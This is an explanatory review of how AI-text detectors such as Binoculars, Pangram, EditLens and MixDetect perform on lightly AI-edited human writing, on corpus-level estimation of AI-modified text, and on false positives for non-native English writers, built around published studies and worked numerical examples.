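*TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from surveys of how Wikipedia editors use language models. Six models wrote the opening paragraph of a section, continued a paragraph a person had begun, summarized an article, or rewrote a biased sentence in neutral language. The benchmark has 152,910 machine texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese, each with a human counterpart, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the accuracy of four ready-made detectors on English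 text by GPT-4o. The "generic" column covers articles GPT-4o wrote from only a title.

| Detector | Generic | Opening paragraph | Continuation | Summary | Neutral rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 97% | 56% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Desklib | 93% | 73% | 67% | 72% | 55% |
| RADAR | 92% | 61% | 58% | 54% | 55% |
| e5-small | 98% | 68% | 68% | 70% | 56% |

Only the neutral rewrite is editing in the ordinary sense, and every detector's accuracy on it was close to chance. When Quaremba and colleagues reset the threshold of Binoculars for each task, its accuracy on neutral rewrites of English sentences was still only 51.9%, so a badly placed threshold doesn't fully explain the poor results.

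Lightly edited text is hard to judge partly because a single sentence contains so little evidence. Two classifiers that Quaremba and colleagues trained on this task reached 63% to 65% on English sentences and 79% to 81% on English paragraphs.

### How a few edits move an average

The low flag rates of some detectors and the high rates of others look contradictory, but a detector that averages surprise over a text can produce both. Suppose that human text averages 4.0 bits of surprise per token, AI-generated text averages 3.0, and the detector flags anything below 3.5. A model then edits 5% of the tokens on a human page and replaces them with tokens that carry 3 bits each. These numbers are invented, but they show that the result depends on which tokens the model replaces:

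| Tokens replaced | Average before | Average after | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% that were ordinary, at 4 bits | 4.0 | 3.95 | Not flagged |
| 5% that were typos or odd forms, at 14 bits | 4.0 | 3.45 | Flagged |

In the upper row, each replacement removes 1 bit, so replacing 5% of the tokens lowers the page's average by only 0.05 bits per token, which makes the edits practically undetectable. The model would have to replace half of the page's ordinary tokens to bring the average down to the threshold.

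In the lower row, each replacement lowers the surprise by 11 bits, and 5% of 11 is 0.55. A surprise of 14 bits means the scoring model gave the token a probability of about 1 in 16,000, which is plausible for a misspelling or for "seen" in "so we seen the storm". An editor who fixes only mistakes therefore changes very few words but removes the least predictable ones.

Correcting the errors gets this page flagged only because the rest of it was already predictable. Its other tokens average 3.47 bits, just below the threshold, so only the errors kept the page's average above it. If a writer with a less predictable style made the same errors, and her correct words averaged 4.0 bits, her page would average 4.5 bits before the correction and 3.95 after, and the detector would pass it both times. By this reasoning, people who write plainly and make mistakes run the highest risk of being flagged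 when they let a model fix their grammar.

The example describes a detector that uses plain perplexity, but it should carry over to Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. Both compare the actual surprise with the surprise that the scoring model expected. The expected value at a given position depends on the preceding words, so correcting a typo there lowers the actual surprise and leaves the expected one alone. (It can change the expected values for later words, which the example ignores.)

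### Which parts of the explanation have evidence

In *Classification of Human- and AI-Generated Texts* (2023), an automatic grammar checker found more spelling and grammar errors in human texts than in texts that ChatGPT had generated or rephrased. *Who Wrote This?* (2024) bases a detector, GECScore, on this difference. GECScore has a language model correct a text's grammar, then measures how similar the corrected version is to the original. Human text tends to change more. In tests by Quaremba and colleagues, GECScore reached 73.8% accuracy on neutral rewrites of English paragraphs, compared with 57.1% for Binoculars. This suggests that the rewriting models had cleaned up the text in a way that detectors can measure.

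If corrections cause most of the added flags, flag rates should rise steeply with the earliest edits and then level off. GLTR's results in APT-Eval look like this. It flagged 6.83% of the originals, 26.85% of texts after a request for 1% edits, 40.87% after GPT-4o's extremely minor polish, and 42.81% after its minor polish, which changed more than twice as much text. Llama 3.1 70B changed 6% of the text in its extremely minor polish and GPT-4o changed 15%, yet GLTR flagged almost the same share of both. This is only suggestive, because many human texts may have scored close to GLTR's threshold before editing, and even small changes would push them over it.

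A better test would use text that humans edited without AI. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) came close to this in *Style as a Confound*, using 135,389 documents, mostly academic and admissions writing, from a company that edits English for non-native speakers. Human editors did the work, and the company let them use AI only to check for mechanical errors. About three-quarters of the documents date from 2018 to 2022, which Park, Jeong and Kim treat as the period before ChatGPT.

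In the paper's main results, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2% of those earlier documents before editing and 31.6% after. (Another table gives 24.7% and 30.1%.) LastDE+, another statistical detector, went from 19.9% to 27.3%. A score based only on how probable the words are also rose slightly, and tended to rise more for documents with heavier edits. So careful editing by people can make a text look more like AI output to a detector that measures predictability.

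The effect was much smaller than the one in the invented example. Editors typically added and deleted characters equal to 17.5% of the original, which changed Fast-DetectGPT's flag rate by about six percentage points. The amount of editing explained no more than about 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes. Binoculars flagged almost nothing before or after editing. Park and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5 on rescaled scores, at which the simplest detectors flagged nearly every document, so those detectors' flag rates are uninformative. One of the three authors works for the editing company.

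A direct test of this explanation would measure the surprise of each token before and after a light AI edit, then separate the corrected errors from the other changes. None of these studies did this, though APT-Eval contains the pairs of texts needed. The explanation is consistent with what statistical detectors do, but nobody has shown how much of their error it accounts for.

This explanation also doesn't apply to trained classifiers, which don't average surprise. In Park and colleagues' study, the same human edits moved two of the three classifiers in the opposite direction. One of them, MAGE, flagged 16.7% of the early documents before editing and 7.6% after. A classifier relies on whatever separated the two groups in its training data, which may have little to do with correctness. Quaremba and colleagues found that a classifier trained on generic Wikipedia articles relied heavily on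 formatting marks such as "==" and "#", which surround section headings. A lightly edited paragraph has no such marks, so such a classifier would miss it. Classifiers that have learned the words that a particular model overuses could make the opposite error and flag a page because an edit introduced a few of them. That would fit the Arabic results, where flag rates depended heavily on which model did the polishing.

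### Human ideas in a model's words

When a model paraphrases a person's text, it expresses the person's ideas in its own wording. This goes beyond light editing, but models often paraphrase when asked to "improve" a text.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, studied abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They used Pangram and GPTZero with a threshold of 0.5, and neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote three new versions of each abstract:

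| What Gemini did | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrote the abstract | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Rewrote it with the full article as context | 80.1% | 45.4% |
| Wrote a new abstract from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |

People had done the research and written the article in every case, so the flag rates depend on who chose the words. Karr and colleagues also conclude that the scores respond to traces of a model in the wording and contain no information about whose ideas the text expresses.

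They call the top row "light" editing, but their prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, and it required at least some changes. The 64.4% therefore doesn't estimate how often Pangram flags text with only its grammar corrected. It shows that current commercial detectors flag a good deal of reworked human text at an ordinary threshold, which the APT-Eval results couldn't show. Raising the threshold moderately doesn't help much. Among rewritten abstracts from 2023 to 2025, raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share flagged from 85.1% to 79.8%.

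Karr and colleagues could count the flags on the older originals as mistakes only because those abstracts predate ChatGPT. Pangram also flagged 14.9% of the original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, with rates of 26.6% in theology and 2.1% in chemistry. Some of those authors had probably used AI, but nobody knows which ones, so nobody can tell which of these flags are mistakes. A developer filtering recent web pages has the same problem.

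*SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI text in math-heavy writing, reports that its two-class detectors could not separate AI-polished human passages from AI-generated ones. It then introduces a detector with a third class for polished text.

Cheaper detectors may make the opposite error and miss text that AI has paraphrased. The opening paragraphs and summaries in the Wikipedia study were also based on human content, and Binoculars was right on only 56% to 58% of them. The two studies used different texts and models, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer who can afford only a statistical detector for a whole crawl should expect to miss many paraphrases that a commercial product would flag. Paraphrasing AI-generated text to disguise its origin also makes detection harder.

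An AI paraphrase that a detector misses matters less to a developer who wants the facts in human-written text than to one who wants varied phrasing. But Karr and colleagues did not check whether Gemini's versions kept the scientific meaning of the originals, so the facts may have changed too.

### A limit on every detector

Better detectors would reduce these errors, but Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues showed in 2023 that there is a mathematical limit on how well any detector can do. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. For any set of possible texts, such as "all texts that contain a semicolon", a human text has some probability of belonging to the set, and so does a machine text. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities that any set can produce. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if they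 never produce the same text.

The texts that a detector flags are also a set. The share of machine texts in that set can therefore exceed the share of human texts by at most TV:

share of machine texts caught ≤ false positive rate + TV

If TV is 0.1, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 11% of the machine texts. Adding up this limit over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, and remembering that no detector can catch more than 100%, gives the bound on AUROC:

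AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.1 this is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than guessing. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that as language models write more like people, TV will shrink and detection will become unreliable.

The same bound holds when lightly edited text takes the place of AI-generated text. If a grammar checker finds nothing to fix on 90% of the pages people run through it, the collections of pages before and after the check differ by a total variation distance of at most 0.1, so no detector can tell them apart with an AUROC above 0.595. This limit is harmless because the unchanged pages contain no AI wording, but it means a detector can't reveal how many people used the tool.

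However, small edits can still produce a large total variation distance (TV). If a model added one unusual character to every page it edited, and people never typed that character, TV would be 1 and detection would be trivial. TV depends on how consistently the edits leave traces that human writing lacks. Nobody knows the TV between untouched and lightly edited web pages, so the bound doesn't predict how well a real detector would do on them.

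Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound is too pessimistic because it assumes that the detector sees only one sample. For example, suppose one coin lands heads 55% of the time and another 45%, which is a TV of 0.1. Guessing which coin was tossed from the majority result is right 55% of the time after one toss, about 84% after 101 tosses, and about 98% after 401.

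A detector can distinguish edited text from human text more reliably when it has many independent samples that all come from the same source. The total variation distance (TV) between collections of n samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, so enough samples can achieve any AUROC below 1 unless the two sources are identical. The number of samples needed is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so a detector needs four times as many samples if that distance halves.

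As expected, Chakraborty and colleagues found that a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when they gave it two independent passages from the same source instead of one. Longer passages also helped, even after an automatic paraphraser had reworded the machine text, though paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%. They tested text generated by models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, not human text with light AI edits.

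Chakraborty and colleagues' reply works best for their own example, a suspicious social media account, because an account has many posts to examine. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues note in their 2023 survey of both results, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, that the amount of text available from one source depends on the application. A corpus filter has to judge one page at a time, using only the text on that page. The page's sentences also share a topic and a writer, so they aren't independent, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that dependence raises the number of samples needed.

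A longer page makes light AI editing easier to detect only if it contains more edits. If a model changed something in every paragraph, a long page offers more evidence than a short one. This is consistent with detectors doing better on Wikipedia paragraphs than on single sentences. But if the model fixed three typos in a 2,000-word essay, most of the essay is human text, and more of that text would dilute the evidence further.

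A developer could instead pool all the pages from one website. That might show that AI has edited many of them, but not which ones, unless the whole site was written and edited in the same way.

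## Estimating how much of a text was edited

A detector can estimate how much a page was edited instead of sorting it into one of two classes. It might score an untouched page at 0, a page with a few reworded sentences at 0.2 and a full rewrite at 0.9, and the developer could then decide how much editing to accept. EditLens, which Thai and colleagues released in October 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, works this way. Most of its authors work for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector based on it, so tests by outsiders matter a good deal.

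### Learning from pairs of texts

Web pages aren't labeled with how much AI editing they contain, so Thai and colleagues made their own examples. They started with human texts from before 2022, including news stories, reviews and educational web articles. They gathered 303 editing prompts, such as "Make this more descriptive", and had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash apply them to these texts. They also generated a fully AI-written counterpart of each human text. The training set has about 60,000 texts, according to Pangram.

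Few of the 303 prompts ask for light editing. Only six concern grammar and mechanics, while 84 ask for a different tone or style and 59 ask for more detail.

Because Thai and colleagues had both versions of every edited text, they could measure the distance between them automatically. Their first measure is cosine distance. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have lists that point in similar directions. If a and b are the lists for the original and the edited text,

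cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. It mostly tracks changes in meaning, so changing "we was" to "we were" should barely affect it.

The second measure, soft n-grams, compares short phrases of n words, called n-grams. An ordinary n-gram comparison counts how many n-grams of one text occur word for word in the other. The soft version also counts a phrase from the edited text as a match if its embedding is close enough to that of some phrase in the original. The distance is the share of phrases in the edited text that have no match.

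Suppose a person wrote "The ferry was late so we waited outside" and a model changed it to "The ferry was delayed, so we shivered outdoors". The table uses two-word phrases, invented similarities and a cutoff of 0.8:

| Phrase in the edited sentence | Closest phrase in the original | Similarity | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the ferry | the ferry | 1.00 | Yes |
| ferry was | ferry was | 1.00 | Yes |
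| was delayed | was late | 0.90 | Yes |
| delayed so | late so | 0.85 | Yes |
| so we | so we | 1.00 | Yes |
| we shivered | we waited | 0.60 | No |
| shivered outdoors | waited outside | 0.65 | No |

Two of the seven phrases have no match, so the distance is 2/7, or 0.286. Exact matching would give 4/7, because it would treat "delayed" as entirely new. Soft n-grams can miss deletions, though. If the model had cut the sentence to "The ferry was late", every remaining phrase would have a match and the distance would be 0.

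Thai and colleagues then converted each distance into a training label between 0 and 1:

label = (distance − low) / (high − low)

Any distance below the low value gets a label of 0, and any distance above the high value gets a 1. The low and high values are 0.06 and 0.72 for soft n-grams, and 0.03 and 0.15 for cosine distance. The ferry sentence has a soft n-gram distance of 0.286, so its label is (0.286 − 0.06) / (0.72 − 0.06), or about 0.34.

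EditLens set the low values for its training labels by inspecting edits judged too small to change who wrote the text, such as an added comma or a corrected typo. As a result, it learns to score the lightest edits as human. This suits a developer who wants to keep pages with corrected grammar, but one who wants to remove every page that AI has touched can't expect to find the most lightly edited pages by lowering the threshold, because the training labels treat them as untouched.

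In the last step, Thai and colleagues trained language models with 3 to 24 billion parameters to predict the numeric label from the edited text alone, which is all that a crawler collects. Some versions predict the number directly. Others assign probabilities to four to six buckets and average the buckets' midpoints, weighted by those probabilities. With four equal buckets on a scale from 0 to 1, the midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.325.

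### Why the score is an average

Many different drafts can lead to the same published text, and the text doesn't show which one the writer started from. Suppose a training set contains ten identical copies of a short page, each from a different writer. Seven people wrote the page exactly as it stands, so their copies are labeled 0. Two had a model smooth a few phrases, so their copies are labeled 0.2. One had a model rewrite a rough draft, so that copy is labeled 0.9.

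The detector sees the same words each time and must give all ten copies the same score. If training penalizes the squared error, the best score is the mean of the labels:

(7 × 0 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.13

None of the ten pages has a true value of 0.13. In general, the best prediction for a text y is the conditional expectation E[Δ(X, y) | Y = y], where X is the unknown original and Δ is the distance between the two, converted to a label. Real pages rarely repeat word for word, but a detector has to treat pages that look alike the same way.

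The average also depends on how common editing is. If 97 of every 100 pages that looked like this one were untouched, two were smoothed and one was rewritten, the best score would be 0.013 instead of 0.13. EditLens was trained on a dataset built around AI editing, so its scores may be too high on a crawl where people wrote most of the pages. The scores are safer for ranking pages than for estimating how much of a given page a model changed.

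### The developers' own results

Thai and colleagues tested EditLens on sorting texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. They report F1, which combines the share of a detector's labels that are right with the share of the relevant texts that it finds, and is high only if both are. The three-way figure averages the F1 of the three classes. They gave the two-class detectors a second threshold, so that a middling score meant "edited". The last column gives the correlation between each detector's score and the edit distance of the polished texts in APT-Eval:

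| Detector | Three-way F1 | F1 on edited texts | Correlation with edit distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 50.1% | 37.4% | 0.33 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 56.8% | 61.0% | 0.33 |
| Pangram, earlier two-class model | 69.5% | 43.2% | 0.62 |
| GPTZero | 72.7% | 50.9% | not reported |
| EditLens, cosine labels | 90.4% | 86.8% | 0.80 |

Fast-DetectGPT's score of 61.0% on edited texts overstates its performance, because its F1 on human texts was only 25.1%. The abstract also reports a two-way F1 of 94.7% for EditLens, but that figure isn't in the October 2025 version's table of two-way results.

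The comparison favors EditLens because its training texts came from the same models and the same kinds of sources as the test texts, and were labeled by the same rule. Its three-way F1 fell from 90.4% to 86.6% on emails and to 85.0% on texts written or edited by Llama 3.3 70B, neither of which was in its training data. The APT-Eval result is stronger evidence because other researchers made those texts. A correlation of 0.80 means that the score accounts for about 64% of the variation in how much the text changed.

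The labels are only a rough measure of editing. Three people with long experience of AI text picked the more heavily edited text in each pair they were shown. Thai and colleagues compared these choices with the automatic distances using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.67 for cosine distance and 0.66 for soft n-grams.

In a case study closer to everyday use, Thai and colleagues edited 197 human-written texts with nine of Grammarly's built-in prompts. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while requests to summarize the text or make it more detailed produced the highest.

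One AI edit raised the EditLens score of a human text by 0.38 on average, but lowered that of an AI-generated text by 0.05. When human experts edited AI-generated text, the score fell in 88.9% of cases, by 0.33 on average. The score therefore reflects how much of the wording resembles a model's, regardless of who wrote the first draft, and isn't simply a count of changes. A middling score could come from a human text that a model polished or an AI-generated text that a person reworked.

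### The categories in Pangram 3.0

Pangram 3.0, a version of the company's commercial detector based on EditLens, turns the score into labels: fully human, lightly edited, moderately edited, heavily edited or fully AI. Pangram illustrates them with a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro that ChatGPT edited in three ways:

| Request to ChatGPT | Score | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
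| Clean it up for a literary journal | 0.52 | Lightly edited |
| Make the language more vibrant | 0.79 | Moderately edited |
| Rewrite it in Ishiguro's style | 0.89 | Fully AI |

A score of 0.52 doesn't mean the model wrote half the paragraph. If the cutoffs are the same for every text, the "heavily edited" category has to fit between 0.79 and 0.89, so small differences in score matter more at that end of the scale. The third version counts as fully AI even though a person supplied its argument.

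To measure false positives, Pangram ran the detector on peer reviews submitted to ICLR in 2022. It labeled about 1 in 1,000 lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 moderately edited, 1 in 10,000 heavily edited, and none fully AI. These rates are very low, but peer reviews are much more uniform than a web crawl. Pangram 3.0 found some AI assistance in more than half of the reviews for the 2026 conference. One reviewer reported that she had used a language model to smooth the English in all her reviews and that Pangram had labeled every one fully human. This is only an anecdote, but it is consistent with the detector having learned to ignore the smallest edits.

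### Tests by outsiders

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tested two small, publicly available EditLens models. The larger one, like open Pangram, is a version of Llama-3.2-3B, so the results are relevant to detectors that a developer could afford to run on a web crawl. The study didn't test Pangram's commercial product.

The three researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-oss 120B edit 980 human documents using 31 prompts from EditLens's own test set. Repeating each prompt with different target amounts of editing gave them 273,420 edited texts. They measured how many words had actually changed and split the detector's score into three zones, with human below 0.16 and generated above 0.63. The results for the larger model were:

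| Share of words changed | Human zone | Edited zone | Generated zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 20% | 58.0% | 42.0% | 0.1% |
| 20% to 40% | 14.4% | 82.8% | 2.8% |
| 40% to 60% | 4.8% | 77.7% | 17.5% |
| 60% to 80% | 1.4% | 59.9% | 38.6% |
| Over 80% | 3.0% | 50.0% | 47.0% |

In the first row, the most relevant to light editing, more than half of the texts passed as human, as did 41.7% of all texts edited with the grammar prompt. A developer who wanted to remove lightly edited texts would therefore miss a large share of them. Almost none landed in the generated zone, so a developer who removed only that zone would keep nearly all of them. This clearly improves on two-class detectors such as GLTR.

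Shan and colleagues picked the two cutoffs that worked best on their test texts, so results on new text would probably be somewhat worse. They also report an AUROC of 0.97 for distinguishing edited text from human text, but this mostly reflects heavier editing, because only about 2% of the edited texts had 20% or fewer of their words changed.

The results still depended on the editing model. Overall, 40.4% of Llama-edited texts fell in the generated zone, compared with 11.5% of GPT-oss-edited texts. A degree estimator reduces but doesn't remove the problem that two-class detectors have with different editing models.

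EditLens had more difficulty separating heavily edited text from generated text, with an AUROC of 0.85. Shan and colleagues got 0.98 with a much simpler classifier that uses 14 countable features, such as vocabulary variety and sentence length. It did worse at separating edited text from human text, with an AUROC of 0.80. Because these features don't require a large language model, a developer could compute them for a whole crawl with little computing power. Unlike EditLens, however, the simple classifier was trained on the same kinds of text, and on output from the same models, that it was tested on.

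*MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026, a different team from Fast-DetectGPT's) reports a second outside test, which used the smaller of the two public models, based on RoBERTa. The model's three-way F1 was 88.1% on the EditLens test set and 67.4% on emails. Thai and colleagues' best model lost only about four points on emails, so a developer can't assume that the small public model handles new kinds of text as well as the large one.

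### Locating the edited words

A single score for a page can't distinguish small changes throughout from one heavily rewritten paragraph. MixDetect, a detector from Bao, Ren and colleagues, scores each word to make that distinction.

The detector was trained on the EditLens pairs. A program aligns each edited text with its original and sorts the words of the edited version into kept, substituted and inserted. It labels kept words "unedited" and the rest "edited". A substituted word gets an intensity of 1 minus its similarity to the word it replaced, and an inserted word gets an intensity of 1. The detector learns to predict, from the edited text alone, the probability that a model edited each word and the intensity of the edit if so.

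In the ferry sentence, the model replaced three of the eight words. Suppose the intensities are 0.2 for "delayed", 0.6 for "shivered" and 0.1 for "outdoors". The scope Q is the share of words edited, the intensity M is the average over the edited words, and their product S is the overall amount:

Q = 3/8 = 0.375, M = (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.3, S = 0.375 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

A sentence of the same length with one word replaced at an intensity of 0.9 would also have an S of 0.11, but a Q of only 0.125.

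On the EditLens test set, MixDetect gave a randomly chosen edited word a higher score than a randomly chosen unedited word 88.5% of the time. The two words can come from different texts, however, so part of this result may come from recognizing heavily edited documents rather than finding the edits within them. Estimates of intensity were weaker, with a correlation of 0.38 between predicted and measured intensities among substituted words.

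The most useful result for corpus filtering is that human editing did not raise the average S. Bao, Ren and colleagues took 86 essays that writers had revised without AI and compared the original and revised drafts with AI-edited versions. The average S was 0.011 for both the original and revised drafts and 0.594 for the AI-edited versions, and in all 86 cases the AI-edited version scored higher than either draft. Human editing had raised Fast-DetectGPT's flag rate in Park and colleagues' study, so a detector that isn't affected by it is a real advance, although 86 essays is a small test.

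On APT-Eval, average S rose from 0.085 for the lightest requested polish to 0.317 for the heaviest. Most of the increase came from the models changing more words, while the average size of each change stayed about the same.

MixDetect misses some light edits. It ignores punctuation, so it doesn't register commas that a model corrected, and it has no label for deleted words because they leave no position in the edited text to mark. Its labels also come from an automatic alignment that treats editing as a series of word changes. That simplification is useful for blended text, but it doesn't fully capture edits that reorganize a sentence.

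Cutting the edited words would leave broken sentences. A developer could instead keep the whole page as context but not train the new model to predict the words that MixDetect marks as edited. Bao, Ren and colleagues didn't test this method. Because MixDetect's word scores are so uncertain, it would also exclude many of the writer's own words from the prediction targets.

### Labels for creator and editor

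Neither EditLens nor MixDetect directly identifies who wrote the first draft. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents RACE, a detector that sorts texts into four classes by creator and editor. In principle, this separates pages that a person drafted and a model polished from pages that a model drafted and a person polished, even when both get the same mid-range EditLens score. A developer who wants human facts and opinions would prefer the pages that people drafted.

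The creator and editor labels don't show how much of a text was edited, as Bao, Ren and colleagues point out. A page with two corrected typos and a page with every sentence reworded could have the same creator and editor. A developer who wants to keep only lightly edited text would need to measure how much changed. The more the editor rewrites, the harder it is to infer the creator, since less of the first draft's wording remains.

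### The AI-modified share of a whole collection

Some decisions require knowing only the share of AI-modified text in a collection, not which pages were modified. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimates this share, α, by treating the collection as a mixture of human and AI-modified documents.

One word is enough to show the idea. Shan and colleagues found "notably" 27 times as often in their AI-edited texts as in human ones. Suppose, with less extreme invented numbers, that "notably" appears in 2% of human pages and 20% of AI-modified pages, and that a developer finds it in 5% of a new collection. Then

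0.05 = (1 − α) × 0.02 + α × 0.20

and α = (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.20 − 0.02), or about 17%.

The same word is poor evidence about any single page. In this collection, a page that contains "notably" has a 67% chance of being AI-modified, and a page without it still has a 14% chance. But over 100,000 independent pages the random errors nearly cancel, so the sampling uncertainty in α is less than one percentage point.

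Liang and colleagues use many words at once. They estimate how likely each document x would be under human and AI word frequencies, and choose the α that maximizes

Σ log[(1 − α) P_human(x) + α P_AI(x)]

summed over the documents. For peer reviews at several AI conferences after ChatGPT's release, they estimated that between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text had been substantially modified by a language model, meaning beyond spell-checking or minor changes.

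Even with a large sample, the estimate can be wrong if the assumptions about the two sources are wrong. If people have picked up "notably" from AI text and it now appears in 3% of human pages, the true share in the example is about 12%, not 17%. Light editing can also produce a low α. If "notably" appears in 4% of lightly edited pages, a collection made up entirely of such pages would get an α of about 11%, although a model had edited every page. α is the share of reference AI text that, mixed with human text, would give the same word frequency, so a low α doesn't rule out widespread light editing.

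A corpus builder can still use the estimate to compare sources. If the estimated share is 3% for one group of websites and 40% for another, a compute-heavy detector is more useful on the second group, or the builder might leave that group out. The same equation works with a detector's flags in place of a word, using the detector's false positive rate and the share of AI text it catches.

Comparing the estimate before and after filtering can show how much AI-modified text a filter left behind, but only if the estimate and the filter rely on different evidence. If the estimate is based on how often "notably" appears, a filter that removed every page containing that word would bring the estimate down to zero while leaving most of the AI-modified pages in the corpus.

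## False positives on non-native writers

A false positive rate is an average over many writers, and one group can account for most of the errors. Researchers have worried most about people who write in English as a second language. If a filter wrongly flags their pages more often than other people's, it discards human text and reduces their share of the English the model learns from.

### The TOEFL essays

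Much of this worry began with a small experiment by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), reported in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. In March 2023, they ran 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by US eighth graders through seven detectors: Originality.ai, Quill.org, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero, ZeroGPT and OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and date from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT.

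On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the US essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

Liang and colleagues' explanation is that people writing in a second language use a narrower range of words and sentence structures. A language model finds the common choices easy to predict, so the text has low perplexity. The 18 essays that every detector flagged did have lower perplexity than the rest. To test the idea further, they had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with word choices more like a native speaker's, and rewrite the US essays with simpler ones:

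| Essays | Average share flagged |
| --- | --- |
| TOEFL, as written | 61.22% |
| TOEFL, vocabulary enriched by ChatGPT | 11.77% |
| US eighth grade, as written | 5.19% |
| US eighth grade, vocabulary simplified by ChatGPT | 56.65% |

ChatGPT did both rewrites, so if the detectors had been responding only to its wording, the flag rate should have risen both times. The fall in the TOEFL rate is therefore good evidence that vocabulary mattered. The rise for the US essays is weaker evidence, because ChatGPT's style may have contributed to it. Rewording also lowered detection of AI-generated text. The detectors caught up to 100% of 31 college application essays written by ChatGPT, but at most 13% after ChatGPT reworked them in "literary language".

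These detectors would have made a very poor filter, because they flagged most of the TOEFL essays written without AI and passed most of the ones that ChatGPT had rewritten.

Liang and colleagues also looked for the perplexity difference in professional writing, using the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, whose submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-native English-speaking countries had lower perplexity (p = 0.035), and the result held after adjusting for the papers' review scores. This is weak evidence, because where an author works is a rough guide to their first language and the paper doesn't report the size of the difference. The significance test was also one-sided, so it tested only for lower perplexity in the non-native group. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

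### Objections to the experiment

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, but a gap of 56 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. With 91 essays, the random error in one detector's flag rate is about five points. The bigger limitation is that all the TOEFL essays came from one forum and one kind of test, so they may not represent non-native writing in general.

A more serious problem is that the two groups differ in much more than their first language. Test takers answering a standard exam question may use phrases they learned while preparing, and eighth graders are about 13 years old. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, uses Russian text to show how much such conditions can matter. When he gave the same models the same tasks and changed only the wording of the instructions, scores fell on three of his four measures of machine-likeness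 and rose on the fourth. The source of a document alone also separated his human texts from his machine texts, with a median AUROC of 1. The TOEFL comparison has the same weakness, since each group came from a single source.

Essay length may also contribute to the gap between the groups. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (Ardito, 2023) reports an objection from Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, that the 91 essays were under 150 words. Some detectors do produce more false flags on short texts. But length could explain the gap only if the US essays were longer or the detectors handled short texts from the two groups differently.

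The detectors have also changed. Most of the seven relied on the old GPT-2 model, and Quill.org has since withdrawn its detector, according to The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023). The 61% figure describes detectors from early 2023 and shouldn't be applied to current ones.

### Later tests

Vendors report that their own detectors don't have this problem, or have it only on short texts. Turnitin, whose detector was not among the seven, says it found no statistically significant bias against English learners. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the company did find a significant difference between native and non-native writers on texts under 300 words, which is below its recommended minimum. Turnitin also reports that false positives were somewhat too common on short submissions in a test of 800,000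 documents, though that test covered documents in general rather than learners' writing in particular. A web crawl contains many pages under 300 words, so the exception for short texts matters more to a corpus builder than to a university.

Pangram accepts that some detectors flag non-native writers too often, but attributes this to their reliance on perplexity and "burstiness" (how much a text's predictability varies from one part to another). If this were the only cause, a detector that ignored perplexity would wrongly flag native and non-native writers equally often.

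Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, tested this on Czech essays and then on Liang and colleagues' English ones. They used a small Llama model to measure the average surprise per token, in natural-log units, and ran the essays through Plagramme, a commercial detector:

| Essays | Average surprise per token | Flagged by Plagramme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Czech, non-native | 3.48 | 2.0% |
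| Czech, native schoolchildren | 3.19 | 1.0% |
| Czech, advanced non-native | 2.97 | 0% |
| Czech, native, aged 16 to 18 | 2.85 | 3.5% |
| English, TOEFL | 2.50 | 23.1% |
| English, US eighth grade | 2.99 | 0% |

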